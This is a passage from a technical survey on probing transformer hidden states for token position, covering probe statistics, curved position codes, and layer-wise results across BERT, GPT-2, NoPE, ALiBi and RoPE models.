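where $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If only 5% of the variance in a probe's errors lay between documents, the factor for 512-token documents would be about 27. The 51,200 tokens would then be worth about 1,900 independent ones, and a correct confidence interval would be five times as wide as one that treated the tokens as independent.

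*Where's the Plan?* (2026), which trains probes to predict future tokens, computes intervals from about 21,000 tokens, finds them too narrow to see on its plots and calls the curves "essentially noise-free". But those tokens come from only 200 sequences, so under the same 5% assumption the intervals should be about two and a half times as wide, though still narrow.

The simplest solution is to resample documents. The researcher draws 100 documents at random with replacement from a test set of 100, keeps all the tokens of each, and computes the MAE. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual tokens would not help because that method also assumes independence, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out. Resampling whole documents also keeps every position equally represented in each sample.

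*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampled groups of six related comparisons rather than single comparisons, which widened its intervals by 11% to 27%. A document contains hundreds of related tokens, so resampling whole documents could widen the intervals for a position probe's error much more.

Resampling documents works poorly when there are only a few of them. In simulations with about 30 texts per person, Anglin found that resampling people gave 95% confidence intervals that were too narrow. With fewer than 20 people, the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. This is a concern for the tests on longer texts in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, which use 8,192 hidden states per layer from only 16 sequences.

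This kind of interval treats the probe as fixed, but retraining the probe on other documents would also change the score. *Shifting Mechanisms* captures this variation by drawing new training and test prompts eight times, refitting the probe each time, and reporting the standard deviation of the scores. When comparing two layers, it is better to compute the difference in MAE within each document and resample those differences, because some documents are harder for both probes and taking the difference removes much of that shared variation.

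## What linear probes and small networks can each read

A probe's error depends on how hidden states encode position, as well as whether they encode it at all. Linear regression can recover position from one model and almost entirely miss it in another, even when both contain equally exact information about it.

### Toy codes

Suppose that sequences have 1,024 tokens, and that one or two coordinates of each hidden state depend only on position, without any noise.

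In the simplest code, a coordinate rises by the same amount with every token. The positions then lie on a straight line, and linear regression recovers them exactly by rescaling that coordinate.

Now suppose the coordinate equals 1/m at the m-th token, which an attention head can produce under a causal mask by attending equally to all m available tokens. Every position still has its own value, but the whole second half of the sequence falls between 0.001 and 0.002, so a linear probe's predictions barely change there. The best-fitting line predicts position 348 for the 10th token, 508 for the 100th and 524 for the 1,000th, with an $R^2$ of 0.06. An MLP probe can approximate the curve with short straight segments, and 64 ReLU units are enough to keep the error within three tokens at every position. Training may not find that solution, though, because the values at the 500th and 1,000th tokens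 differ by only 0.025 standard deviations after standardization, so the network has to learn an extremely steep function.

A circular code, like the clock hand described earlier, uses the cosine and sine of an angle that grows with position. Regression's accuracy depends on how far the angle turns. Over a full turn, the first and last tokens are neighbours on the circle, so regression predicts a position of about 512 for both, and its $R^2$ is $6/\pi^2$, or 0.61. Over half a turn, the cosine falls steadily from 1 to −1, and $R^2$ rises to $96/\pi^4$, or 0.986, although the predictions at the two ends are 97 tokens off. If the angle turns more than once, several positions share a point and no probe can separate them.

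| Code, without noise | Linear regression | Linear classifier | MLP probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| 1/m | $R^2$ of 0.06 | Exact | Close, if training finds the steep part |
| Half circle | $R^2$ of 0.986 | Exact | Close |
| Full circle | $R^2$ of 0.61 | Exact | Close, except where the ends meet |

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular codes that real language models use for modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Moving a hidden state along the circle changed the model's answer predictably.

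### How a linear classifier reads a curve

It may seem odd that a linear classifier can read a circle exactly. It can because it has separate weights for each position, which is enough to store the average hidden state of every position and pick the nearest one. If $c_k$ is the average at position $k$, the negative squared distance from a hidden state $h$ is

$$
-\|h-c_k\|^2 = -h\cdot h + 2c_k\cdot h - c_k\cdot c_k .
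$$

The term $-h\cdot h$ is the same for every position, so it doesn't affect which position scores highest. The rest is a linear score with weights $2c_k$ and constant $-c_k\cdot c_k$. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), whose method assigns each example to the nearest class average, gives this derivation.

In the 1/m code, for instance, the third token has the value 0.333. The score for position 2 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.333 − 0.25 = 0.083, and the scores for positions 3 and 4 are 0.111 and 0.104. Position 3 correctly gets the highest score.

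A linear classifier can therefore decode any position code that gives each position a distinct average hidden state, provided that the noise is small compared with the gaps between averages. If the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, a hidden state lands closer to a given wrong average than to the correct one 2.3% of the time when the two are four standard deviations apart, and 31% of the time when they are one apart. When the noise is uneven, a trained classifier can do better than picking the nearest average by giving little weight to the directions in which the content of the text varies most.

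In the 1/m code, neighbouring points around the m-th token are only about 1/m² apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 shifts the estimate by about 0.01 tokens at the 10th token, one token at the 100th and 100 tokens at the 1,000th. This loss of precision affects every kind of probe. On the full circle, neighbouring points are always 0.006 apart, so the same noise shifts the estimate by less than 0.02 tokens.

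A good classifier score also doesn't imply that nearby positions have similar hidden states, because the classifier would do just as well after retraining if the averages were shuffled among the positions. Regression is a stricter test, but it can have the same problem. When hidden states have more dimensions than there are positions, and the averages are linearly independent, some linear map sends them to any list of numbers. With 768 dimensions and 512 positions, regression could therefore in principle recover a shuffled code too, if the noise were small. Holding out entire positions, rather than only documents, would expose this, because a probe that had only memorized the training positions couldn't predict the others.

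Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, applied this stricter kind of test to numbers instead of positions. Each number from 0 to 999 has a single embedding in the models they studied, so they had to test their probes on numbers the probes had never seen. They compared four probes on the same embeddings: linear regression, regression with an exponential output, a probe based on binary digits, and one based on sines and cosines of the number. The sinusoidal probe consistently beat the others and was nearly perfect in most models, whereas earlier work using regression had recovered the numbers only roughly. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the comparison to the hidden layers of six models reading ordinary text, and the sinusoidal probe did not do systematically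 worse in any of them.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception in the first study. The sinusoidal probe did poorly on it, although the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A probe that assumes the wrong shape for the representation can fail even when the model handles the quantity very well.

### Different meanings of "linearly decodable"

Papers use "linear probe" for both regression and classification. *Shifting Mechanisms* uses logistic regression with one class for each of 20 list places, which can read position from any arrangement where each place has a distinct average activation. Lequeu and colleagues use ridge regression, which needs a weighted sum of coordinates that rises evenly with position. If the positions were arranged around a full circle without noise, the classifier would reach 100% accuracy and the regression an $R^2$ of 0.61. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention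 Architectures* scores "decodability" with an MLP probe, so its results don't show whether position can be read linearly.

These differences matter especially for negative results. Lequeu and colleagues conclude from an $R^2$ of at most 0.32 that their RoPE model is largely unable to encode absolute position in its hidden states, but a strongly curved encoding of position could produce the same score. Their conclusion is still plausible because their models are encoders, with no causal mask from which to infer position. An MLP probe or a classifier would have tested it more directly.

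Running both kinds of probe on the same hidden states can show where a model changes the form of its information. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) did this for properties such as a series' volatility. The MLP probes reached their best performance at the embedding, before any transformer layer, while the linear probes improved at the feed-forward network. The feed-forward network put information already present in the embedding into a form that the model's linear output layer could read.

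An MLP probe's advantage can also come from its own computation. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), probes predicted the digits of a sum from the hidden state at the equals sign. The MLP probe picked up a pattern that the linear probe did not, and the pattern had disappeared by a later layer. The paper attributes this to the MLP probe solving part of the sum itself. The same could happen with position if a hidden state contained clues that let a capable probe work out the index.

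The phrase "linear representation" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) acknowledges that the company's researchers had conflated two ideas: that each feature is a single direction, and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A curved position code can fit the second idea even if linear regression fails to recover position from it. The update also considers, but does not adopt, a third criterion, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise.

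### Why regression works on sine waves

Each sine-cosine pair in a sinusoidal position vector traces a circle as position increases, and the fastest pair completes about 80 turns over 512 tokens. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) still recovered position from these vectors by linear regression, with a mean absolute error of 0.0 tokens over 512 positions. Each vector had 768 coordinates.

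The explanation lies in the slowest waves. The last sine coordinate at position $i$ is

$$
\sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10{,}000^{766/768}}\right) \approx \sin\!\left(\frac{i}{9{,}763}\right),
$$

so its angle grows from 0 to 511/9,763, or about 0.05 radians (three degrees). A sine wave is almost straight over so short an arc. Multiplying this one coordinate by 9,763 gives 510.8 at position 511, and the error is smaller everywhere else. Regression can reduce it further by adjusting the slope and using other slow waves.

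This works so well because the vectors contain only position. The coordinate changes by just 0.05 over the sequence, so if word content added noise of 0.01, the estimate would move by about 98 tokens. In a real hidden state, regression would have to rely more on faster waves, which cover a larger range but bend more. The slowest wave also bends over longer sequences, turning through 0.84 radians over 8,192 tokens.

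Wang and Chen also tried MLPs, which did worse than linear regression on the held-out positions because they overfitted the 512 examples. A more flexible probe has a lower error only if it has enough training data.

Learned position vectors can also lie on a curve. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three of the 768 dimensions account for about 90% of the variance in the position vectors of the smallest GPT-2 model, and that the positions trace a helix in those three dimensions. Unlike a circle, a helix advances along its axis, and linear regression can use that advance to read position. This may partly explain why Wang and Chen's regression was off by only about one token on GPT-2's table.

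### A curved character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed study of such a curve in a large model concerns a character count, not a token index. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. The count restarts on every line and depends on word lengths, so tokens hundreds of places apart can share the same count. The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

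A linear regression on hidden states from an early layer predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The half-circle code above gives practically the same score, so this result doesn't show that the count lies along a straight line. To see the shape, the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance among these averages, which traced a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions.

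They also found the curve without starting from the count. They had trained a dictionary of 10 million features, each of which detects some pattern in the hidden states. Ten of the features responded to particular ranges of the character count. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widened as the count grew, and two features were active at once for most counts. Hidden states rebuilt from these ten features alone followed nearly the same curve.

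A linear classifier with 150 classes had an RMSE of 5 characters. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the regression's $R^2$ would also correspond to an RMSE of about 5. The true figure is probably a little lower because every line passes through the low counts. The two probes are about equally accurate, so their errors alone would not have revealed the curve. The classifier's individual scores did give a hint of it, because the score for each count fell as the true count moved away from it, then partly recovered further out. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this ripple by compressing vectors that each resemble only their neighbours into five dimensions.

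Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. First, they deleted the directions in which the averages vary most from one early layer. This greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Then they took a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line and changed the apparent count by subtracting the average for the original count and adding the average for another:

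$$
a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .
$$

They substituted the count in three adjacent early layers for the last two tokens, adjusting the earlier token's count to match. The model's prediction of a line break changed with the substituted count, even when they altered only the six dimensions, so the model does use the curve.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve suits the task better than a line, partly because it offers better resolution. If 150 counts lay at equal steps along a ray from the origin, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, and the transformer's normalization steps would undo much of that difference. A curve can keep its points well separated at similar lengths. The count of characters remaining on the line, which they studied only up to 40, needs fewer dimensions, and two hold 92% of its variance.

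The other reason is that a linear map can rotate a curve. An attention head compares the current count with the line width by taking a dot product. If both were single numbers, the product would grow with each of them and would not show when they were close. With curves, certain heads rotate one onto the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the dot product peaks just before the line is full.

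The researchers began the project with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. They write that they did not yet know to separate the character count from the line width, or where in the text to look for the width. A probe is trained to predict only the variable in its labels, and a good fit to the wrong variable would have been hard to recognize.

### Separating position from content by averaging

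Averaging works for token position as well. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, followed this approach, which builds on work by Song and Zhong. They wrote each hidden state as

$$
h_{s,t} = p_t + c_{s,t},
$$

where $p_t$ is the average over many texts at position $t$ and $c_{s,t}$ is the remainder for text $s$. The remainder should mostly reflect content. The averages $p_t$ are the same ones that a nearest-average classifier would store, so their arrangement shows directly what shape a probe has to read.

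According to Lequeu and colleagues, Song and Zhong found that position takes up few dimensions, which are nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those that carry content. This makes position much easier for a linear probe to read. If content varies with a standard deviation of 10 along some direction, it adds no noise to a position reading taken at 90 degrees to that direction, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 to one taken at 80 degrees.

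Lequeu and colleagues tested the idea by building an encoder with a separate 48-dimensional stream for absolute position. After training, two dimensions accounted for 94.1% of the variance in its table of position vectors, and the vectors followed slow waves. In an otherwise similar model that added position vectors to the word embeddings, the top two dimensions accounted for only 23.4%. Position can evidently fit into very few dimensions, but a model that mixes it with content from the start won't necessarily store it so compactly.

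Dong and colleagues applied the averaging to versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter model with NoPE, RoPE and ALiBi. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct averages. By the seventh layer, the averages were spread out over all positions. Dong and colleagues treat distinct averages as a sign of position information, which is reasonable, but a probe is given only one hidden state at a time. With about 32,000 texts, the random error in an average is roughly 1/180 of the variation in a single hidden state. Two positions can therefore have reliably different averages even when it is almost impossible to tell which of the two a single hidden state came from.

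An MLP probe can read position where a linear probe cannot. Suppose every coordinate has mean zero at every position m and variance proportional to 1/m. Neither averaging nor any linear probe would find a signal, but an MLP probe could approximate the vector's squared length, which falls with position. With 1,024 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the squared length would determine m to within about 4%, or about 22 tokens at position 500. Chi and colleagues locate the position signal in the variance of self-attention outputs, and they probed with a two-layer network, which can compute a quantity of this kind.

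## What probes find, layer by layer

A model with learned or sinusoidal position vectors receives absolute position before its first layer, so it makes sense to probe those vectors first. In other models, any position signal has to form inside the network, and probing each layer shows where it appears and fades.

### Position vectors at the input

Wang and Chen compared the learned position tables of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models, which learn to fill in blanked-out words from the words on both sides. GPT-2 is a causal model, which learns to predict the next token. The comparison covered the first 512 positions, each stored as a vector of 768 numbers. They fitted a linear regression on four fifths of the positions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every position had been tested. They also trained a logistic regression to predict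 which of two positions comes later.

| Position vectors | MAE in tokens | Decodability | Errors in judging order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 34.14 | 73% | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 95% | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 99% | 1.56% |
| Sinusoidal | 0.0 | 100% | 5.08% |

Wang and Chen go too far in concluding that the vectors of the two masked models do not capture absolute position. Even BERT's error is far below the constant predictor's error of 128 tokens. With 768 weights and only about 410 training positions, the regression could also fit almost any arrangement of vectors, so its test error measures only how regularly the vectors change from one position to the next. A table could do badly on this test and still give all 512 positions vectors distinct enough for a model to tell them apart.

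The sinusoidal vectors show how much such scores can depend on how the probe is fitted. A linear map recovers their index exactly, so subtracting one index from another would always give the right order, yet the logistic regression made 5% errors. This is probably because the slowest, nearly straight wave changes by only about 0.0001 between neighbouring positions, so ordering neighbours takes very large weights.

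Wang and Chen attribute the differences between the learned tables to the training objective. A masked model can often fill a blank from the nearest words on either side, so it needs information about which tokens are close but not their exact positions in the text. A causal model uses only the preceding words and, they argue, needs more precise positions. The training schedule also affected the position vectors. BERT was trained on sequences of 128 tokens before moving to 512, and the pattern of similarities between its position vectors breaks at position 128. RoBERTa's lower error may come from its larger training batches. A simplified RoBERTa with BERT's batch size produced vectors much like BERT's, but it was also trained on shorter sequences, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

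To test their explanation, the researchers multiplied every position index by four. A 128-token text then used the vectors for positions 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 508, which kept the order, but neighbouring tokens no longer had neighbouring vectors. They trained new models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and copied only the position tables from the existing models. Skipping positions raised the perplexity from 12.45 to 323.12 with BERT's table and from 12.61 to 14.44 with RoBERTa's. With GPT-2's table, it hardly changed (25.83 to 25.74).

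GPT-2's result has a simpler explanation, though. Causal models work nearly as well without any position vectors, so almost any change to those vectors should do little harm. The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa is more informative because both position tables went into the same masked architecture. But on the smaller WikiText-2, the two perplexities rose by similar amounts, 51 and 41 points, and a perplexity of 323 may partly reflect a training run that went wrong.

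### BERT's hidden states

BERT's early hidden states carry position very clearly despite the irregular table. In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) trained linear classifiers to pick out the second through ninth tokens of a sentence. The sentences came from newspaper text and were 10 to 30 tokens long. For each position, the classifier scored every token in the sentence, and its answer was the token with the highest score. In 12-layer BERT, the answers were almost always right in layers 1 to 3. Accuracy fell sharply from layer 4 onwards, and it fell further for later positions in the sentence.

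This result is consistent with the regression's error of 34 tokens because a classifier can identify positions even when they are encoded irregularly. This classifier also only had to handle eight early positions, which occur in nearly all of BERT's training texts.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the earliest positions are easier to identify partly because few kinds of word can begin a sentence, so the part of speech is a clue. By the ninth token, almost any kind of word can occur. When they probed BERT's input vectors without the positional part, accuracy was lower than at any layer, so most of the signal comes from the position vectors.

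Over the same early layers, other classifiers became better at finding a sentence's main auxiliary verb, such as "will" in "the cat that can meow will sleep". Lin and colleagues propose that BERT gradually replaces information about position with information about sentence structure. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't show that one replaces the other, since a vector of 768 numbers can encode both.

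### Four encodings in causal models

Haviv and colleagues ran the founding experiment on causal models. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, that differed only in their positional encoding: learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors, ALiBi or none. Each model trained on 1,024-token sequences from part of the Pile, a large collection of English text from many sources. The researchers then plotted the mean absolute error of each layer's probe against depth.

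At the first layer of the NoPE model, the probe did no better than random guessing. Within four layers it could predict position, and more accurately than the corresponding probe on the ALiBi model. By the middle of the network, its error was about the same as for the model with learned vectors. In the final layers, the error rose in all four models. The predictions for NoPE were also less precise towards the end of the sequence.

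The NoPE model must have derived this information from the causal mask. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a single layer with suitable weights could write the absolute position into one coordinate of the hidden state, so the slower build-up comes from training rather than a limit of the architecture. This build-up also agrees with the position averages that Dong and colleagues computed for their NoPE model, where only the first few positions were distinct after one layer.

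The NoPE model was also nearly as good at predicting text as the models with position encodings. Its perplexity on the Pile was 13.10, against 13.05 with learned vectors, 12.93 with sinusoidal vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi. On WikiText-103, where the models were smaller, the gap between NoPE and learned vectors was wider, at 20.97 against 20.42. Haviv and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on that dataset in which retraining the same model from different random starting points changed the perplexity by up to 0.9. A single gap of this size is therefore weak evidence, but NoPE came last in all eight combinations of dataset, model size and sequence length that they tried, so leaving out the encoding probably does make predictions slightly worse.

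ALiBi had the lowest perplexity in all eight cases, and its lead over NoPE grew from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048. Yet absolute position was harder to decode from its hidden states than from NoPE's. A model therefore doesn't necessarily predict better when its hidden states make position easier to decode, and it can evidently do very well with information about the distance between tokens.

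The masked language model had a perplexity of 147.18 without a position encoding, compared with 4.06 with learned position vectors. This supports the idea that NoPE models depend on the causal mask for order. It doesn't show that a model needs absolute position, because the masked language model with ALiBi, which supplies only distances, had the lowest perplexity, at 4.00.

### The shuffling test

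Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the NoPE model uses the position information that the probe detects. They took 100 inputs from WikiText-103, picked one token at random in each, shuffled all the tokens before it, and measured how well the model predicted the chosen token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. This means the model gave the correct token a probability about 130 times lower if the loss is in bits, or about 1,100 times lower if it is in nats.

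They conclude from this that the NoPE model uses the positional information it acquires. The experiment shows that the model depends heavily on word order, but not that it uses an absolute index, because shuffling changes which words are near each other as well as their absolute positions. If the text reads "the United States of" and the next word is "America", shuffling may put "States" last and move "of" 200 tokens away. A model that used only the last few words, with no information about how far into the text it was, would also fail to predict "America".

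Shuffling also leaves the most relevant index unchanged. If the chosen token is number 300, the model predicts it from the hidden state of token 299, which has the same number of predecessors whether or not they are in order. Any count of preceding tokens in that hidden state should therefore stay roughly the same, even though the loss nearly triples. The data do support the more modest conclusion in the paper's appendix that the model's predictions are not order-invariant.

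### Three kinds of position in small encoders

Lequeu and colleagues studied encoders, which have no causal mask, so a token's position has to come from the encoding or from the ends of the sequence. They trained four small six-layer masked language models on about 22 billion tokens of web text. Three were standard designs that used learned position vectors, a learned distance bias, and RoPE, respectively. The fourth was the model described earlier, which keeps absolute position in a stream separate from the text's content.

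The table gives the $R^2$ at each layer, numbered 1 to 6, for two of the three probing targets described earlier, a token's index and its progress through its segment.

| Target and model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index, learned vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Index, distance bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Index, RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
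| Progress, learned vectors | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Progress, distance bias | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Progress, RoPE | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

With learned position vectors, a probe can decode the token index almost perfectly at first. Its accuracy declines slowly, then drops abruptly in the last layer. The probe's root mean squared error is about 63 tokens at layer 5 and 129 at layer 6, compared with 148 for always predicting the mean. The paper's text gives the layer 6 $R^2$ as 0.34 instead of 0.24, which would mean an error of 120 tokens, but the drop in accuracy is large with either value.

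Lequeu and colleagues describe both the distance-bias and the RoPE model as largely unable to encode absolute position. That description fits the RoPE model better than the distance-bias model, whose $R^2$ of 0.50 at layer 2 corresponds to an error 29% below the baseline. The distance-bias model's position information likely comes from the ends of the sequence. A token near the start has few tokens to its left, and the encoder places special tokens at both ends, so a distance bias can help reveal how close a token is to either end. This signal need not extend to the middle to produce a high $R^2$. A probe that located the first and last 128 tokens exactly, and answered 256 for everything in between, would have an $R^2$ of 0.875.

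The probe for segment number was meant to test whether a model tracks its progress through the sentences of a document. Its scores nearly match those for the index. With learned vectors, they are 0.94 at the first layer, 0.79 at the fifth and 0.23 at the last, and with RoPE they never differ from the index scores by more than 0.02. Since a probe can do well on this target by estimating the index alone, the scores are weak evidence that a model represents sentences as units.

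By contrast, progress through a segment is hard to decode after the first layer but much easier after the second. The position encoding makes little difference by then, evidently because words and punctuation indicate how far along a sentence a token is. In the fourth model, the content stream alone gave an $R^2$ of up to 0.76 for progress, while the position stream gave at most 0.06. A RoPE encoder can thus carry substantial information about local position at a layer where absolute position is barely decodable, so a study that reported only one of these results would misrepresent what the layer contains.

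### Comparing the depth profiles

In *P-Transformer*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) probed English-to-German translation models whose six-layer encoders receive sinusoidal position vectors. For a model that translates single sentences, a linear classifier identified positions very accurately in layers 1 to 3 and less accurately from layer 4 onwards. At the top layer it was exactly right for 62.2% of words and within three positions for 95.1%, so much of the drop in accuracy came from small errors.

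| Study | Model | Probe | Where position is clearest | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | Linear, places 2 to 9 | Layers 1–3 | Less accurate, especially for later places |
| Li and colleagues | Sentence translation encoder, 6 layers | Linear classifier | Layers 1–3 | 62.2% exact |
| Lequeu and colleagues | Encoder with learned vectors, 6 layers | Ridge regression | Layers 1–2, $R^2$ of 0.99 | $R^2$ of 0.24 |
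| Lequeu and colleagues | RoPE encoder, 6 layers | Ridge regression | Layer 3, $R^2$ of 0.32 | $R^2$ of 0.06 |
| Haviv and colleagues | Causal NoPE model, 24 layers | Two-layer classifier | After the first few layers | Error rises again |

The profiles can be compared by shape but not by score, because the probes, sequence lengths and measures all differ. In models that add position vectors to their input, position is easiest to decode in the lowest layers and gets harder to decode with depth. In models that don't, decodability starts low, rises over the first layers and then falls. The RoPE encoder shows a weak version of this second pattern. Its low scores don't necessarily apply to causal RoPE models, where Ruscio and colleagues trace part of the absolute position signal to the causal mask.

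The newer *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* also found that position is easier to decode from NoPE models than from models with a distance-based encoding. The 47% decodability mentioned earlier came from a NoPE model, while otherwise similar models reached 37% with T5 biases and 15% with HoPE, a variant of RoPE that keeps only the faster rotations. These models use a form of attention that selects blocks of text, but NoPE also scored higher than HoPE with ordinary attention. Training a model to use distances seems to leave less absolute position in its hidden states, possibly because its attention concentrates on nearby tokens and so depends less on how many tokens came before.

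### Why position fades in the last layers

Haviv and colleagues cite *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) on the loss of position information in the final layers. This study trained a causal language model, a masked language model and a translation model with the same six-layer architecture and the same data. The researchers compared hidden states directly instead of training a probe. They collected 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, found the five others with the most similar hidden states for each occurrence, and measured how far apart their positions were from that occurrence's. If position strongly shapes the hidden states, the closest matches should come from similar places in their sentences. They did in the early layers, but less so with depth. The effect was stronger in the two language models than in the translation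 encoder.

Voita and colleagues explain this by the two uses of a hidden state: it supplies information to other tokens through attention, and it leads to the model's prediction at its own position. No attention follows the last layer of a language model, so the hidden states there are used only for prediction. Position helps determine which tokens to attend to but seldom helps predict the next word, so training puts little pressure on the last layer to preserve it. In a translation encoder, the final hidden states may still need to carry each word's position because a second network, the decoder, attends to them.

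Lequeu and colleagues tested this explanation with their two-stream model. The standard version predicts the missing word from the content stream alone. They trained a second version that predicts it from both streams. The position probes gave similar results for the two versions up to the fifth layer. At the sixth, $R^2$ dropped markedly only in the second version.

This is good evidence that the prediction objective causes at least part of the drop. But in the standard version, nothing depends on the position stream after the last layer, so training never adjusts that layer's changes to it. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so position may just pass through. The experiment shows that position survives when training leaves it alone and fades when training can use those dimensions for prediction, but it doesn't show whether keeping the position would have made the predictions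 worse.

Information about the previous token also fades where the model forms its prediction, though it can persist elsewhere. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the previous token from the current hidden state. In a standard 12-layer transformer, the probe's loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. The study also trained models with one stream for storing context and another for prediction. In one of these models, probe loss on the prediction stream rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while loss on the storage stream was still only 2.03 at its last layer.

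Depth alone does not seem to be the cause. Zuo and colleagues compared trained and untrained six-layer NoPE models on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had a hidden state more similar to the current token's, which would happen half the time by chance. Averaged over four tasks, this fraction fell from about 0.98 at layer 3 to 0.82 at layer 6 in trained models, but stayed above 0.99 in untrained ones. This measures nearness, not absolute position, but it shows that six layers of causal attention do not by themselves erase such a pattern, and that the fading in the trained models came from training.

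The prediction objective doesn't fully explain the decline in positional precision either. In the sentence translation encoder of Li and colleagues, position became less precise from layer 4 onwards, although the encoder predicts nothing. In the two-stream model, the $R^2$ for the position stream alone fell from 0.99 at layer 1 to 0.89 at layer 5, even though that stream never feeds the prediction directly. Lequeu and colleagues observed that tokens from the same sentence increasingly cluster in this stream, so part of the decline may come from the model turning the position index into something closer to sentence structure.

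Losing position information at the top layer can matter when a later component needs it. Li and colleagues also trained a model to translate whole documents at once. On a small dataset this model failed to learn, and the probe on its top encoder layer was right only 0.5% of the time, or 1.4% when answers within three positions counted. They argue that the missing position information caused the failure, because the decoder had no information about where in the document each hidden state came from. The causation could also run the other way, since a model that fails to train for other reasons may have useless hidden states. Adding position vectors to the queries and keys in every attention layer, along with a relative encoding, let the model train successfully, which supports their account. With a larger dataset, the ordinary document model kept its position information, so this information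 isn't always lost when inputs are long.

It is also unclear how much of the drop is a loss of position information and how much is a change in how position is encoded. Lequeu and colleagues used only linear probes, which can miss a curved position code. The similarity measure used by Voita and colleagues has a related weakness, since growing differences in content can stop position from determining which vectors are closest, even if no position information is lost. Haviv and colleagues used nonlinear probes, which still became less accurate in the final layers, so a change in encoding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

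## How the causal mask creates a position signal

The NoPE models of the previous section receive no position information in their input, so the signal that probes find in them must come from the causal mask. The mask only determines how many tokens each token can attend to, and that number does not automatically appear in the hidden state. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a text that repeats a single token. Every attention weight at the t-th token is then 1/t, but an average of identical values equals that value however many there are. All positions therefore have identical hidden states at every layer, so no probe could tell them apart.

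The causal mask can create a position signal only if the tokens differ from one another. Researchers have worked out what happens when the first token is special, when all the tokens are random, and when neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

### Counting with a marked first token

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that one layer can compute absolute position by constructing a set of weights that does so. Their construction uses three coordinates of the hidden state. The first is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others. The third starts at 0 for every token and receives the result.

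The key matrix reads only the first coordinate, so all keys are the same. Any query then gives every available token the same score, and the softmax gives each of the t tokens a weight of 1/t. The value matrix reads the second coordinate, so the start token has the value 1 and the others have the value 0. The weighted sum is

$$
\frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t},
$$

which the head writes into the third coordinate. The fourth token gets 0.25, for example, and the hundredth gets 0.01. The feed-forward network then converts 1/t into t, which a wide enough ReLU network can do to any desired accuracy over a limited range. (With RoPE, too, the mask makes the number of terms in the softmax denominator grow with position, as Ruscio and colleagues point out.)

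One layer is enough because the head only needs to count the preceding tokens, and a count doesn't depend on their order. Detecting the order takes at least two layers, as the earlier three-word examples illustrated. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) gives the general argument. It also traces the discovery that causal language models work without positional encodings to a 2019 paper, published three years before the one by Haviv and colleagues.

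The construction is sensitive to error in the same way as the 1/m code discussed earlier. If the head writes 1/t + e instead of 1/t, inverting it gives

$$
\frac{1}{1/t + e} = \frac{t}{1 + te} \approx t - t^2 e .
$$

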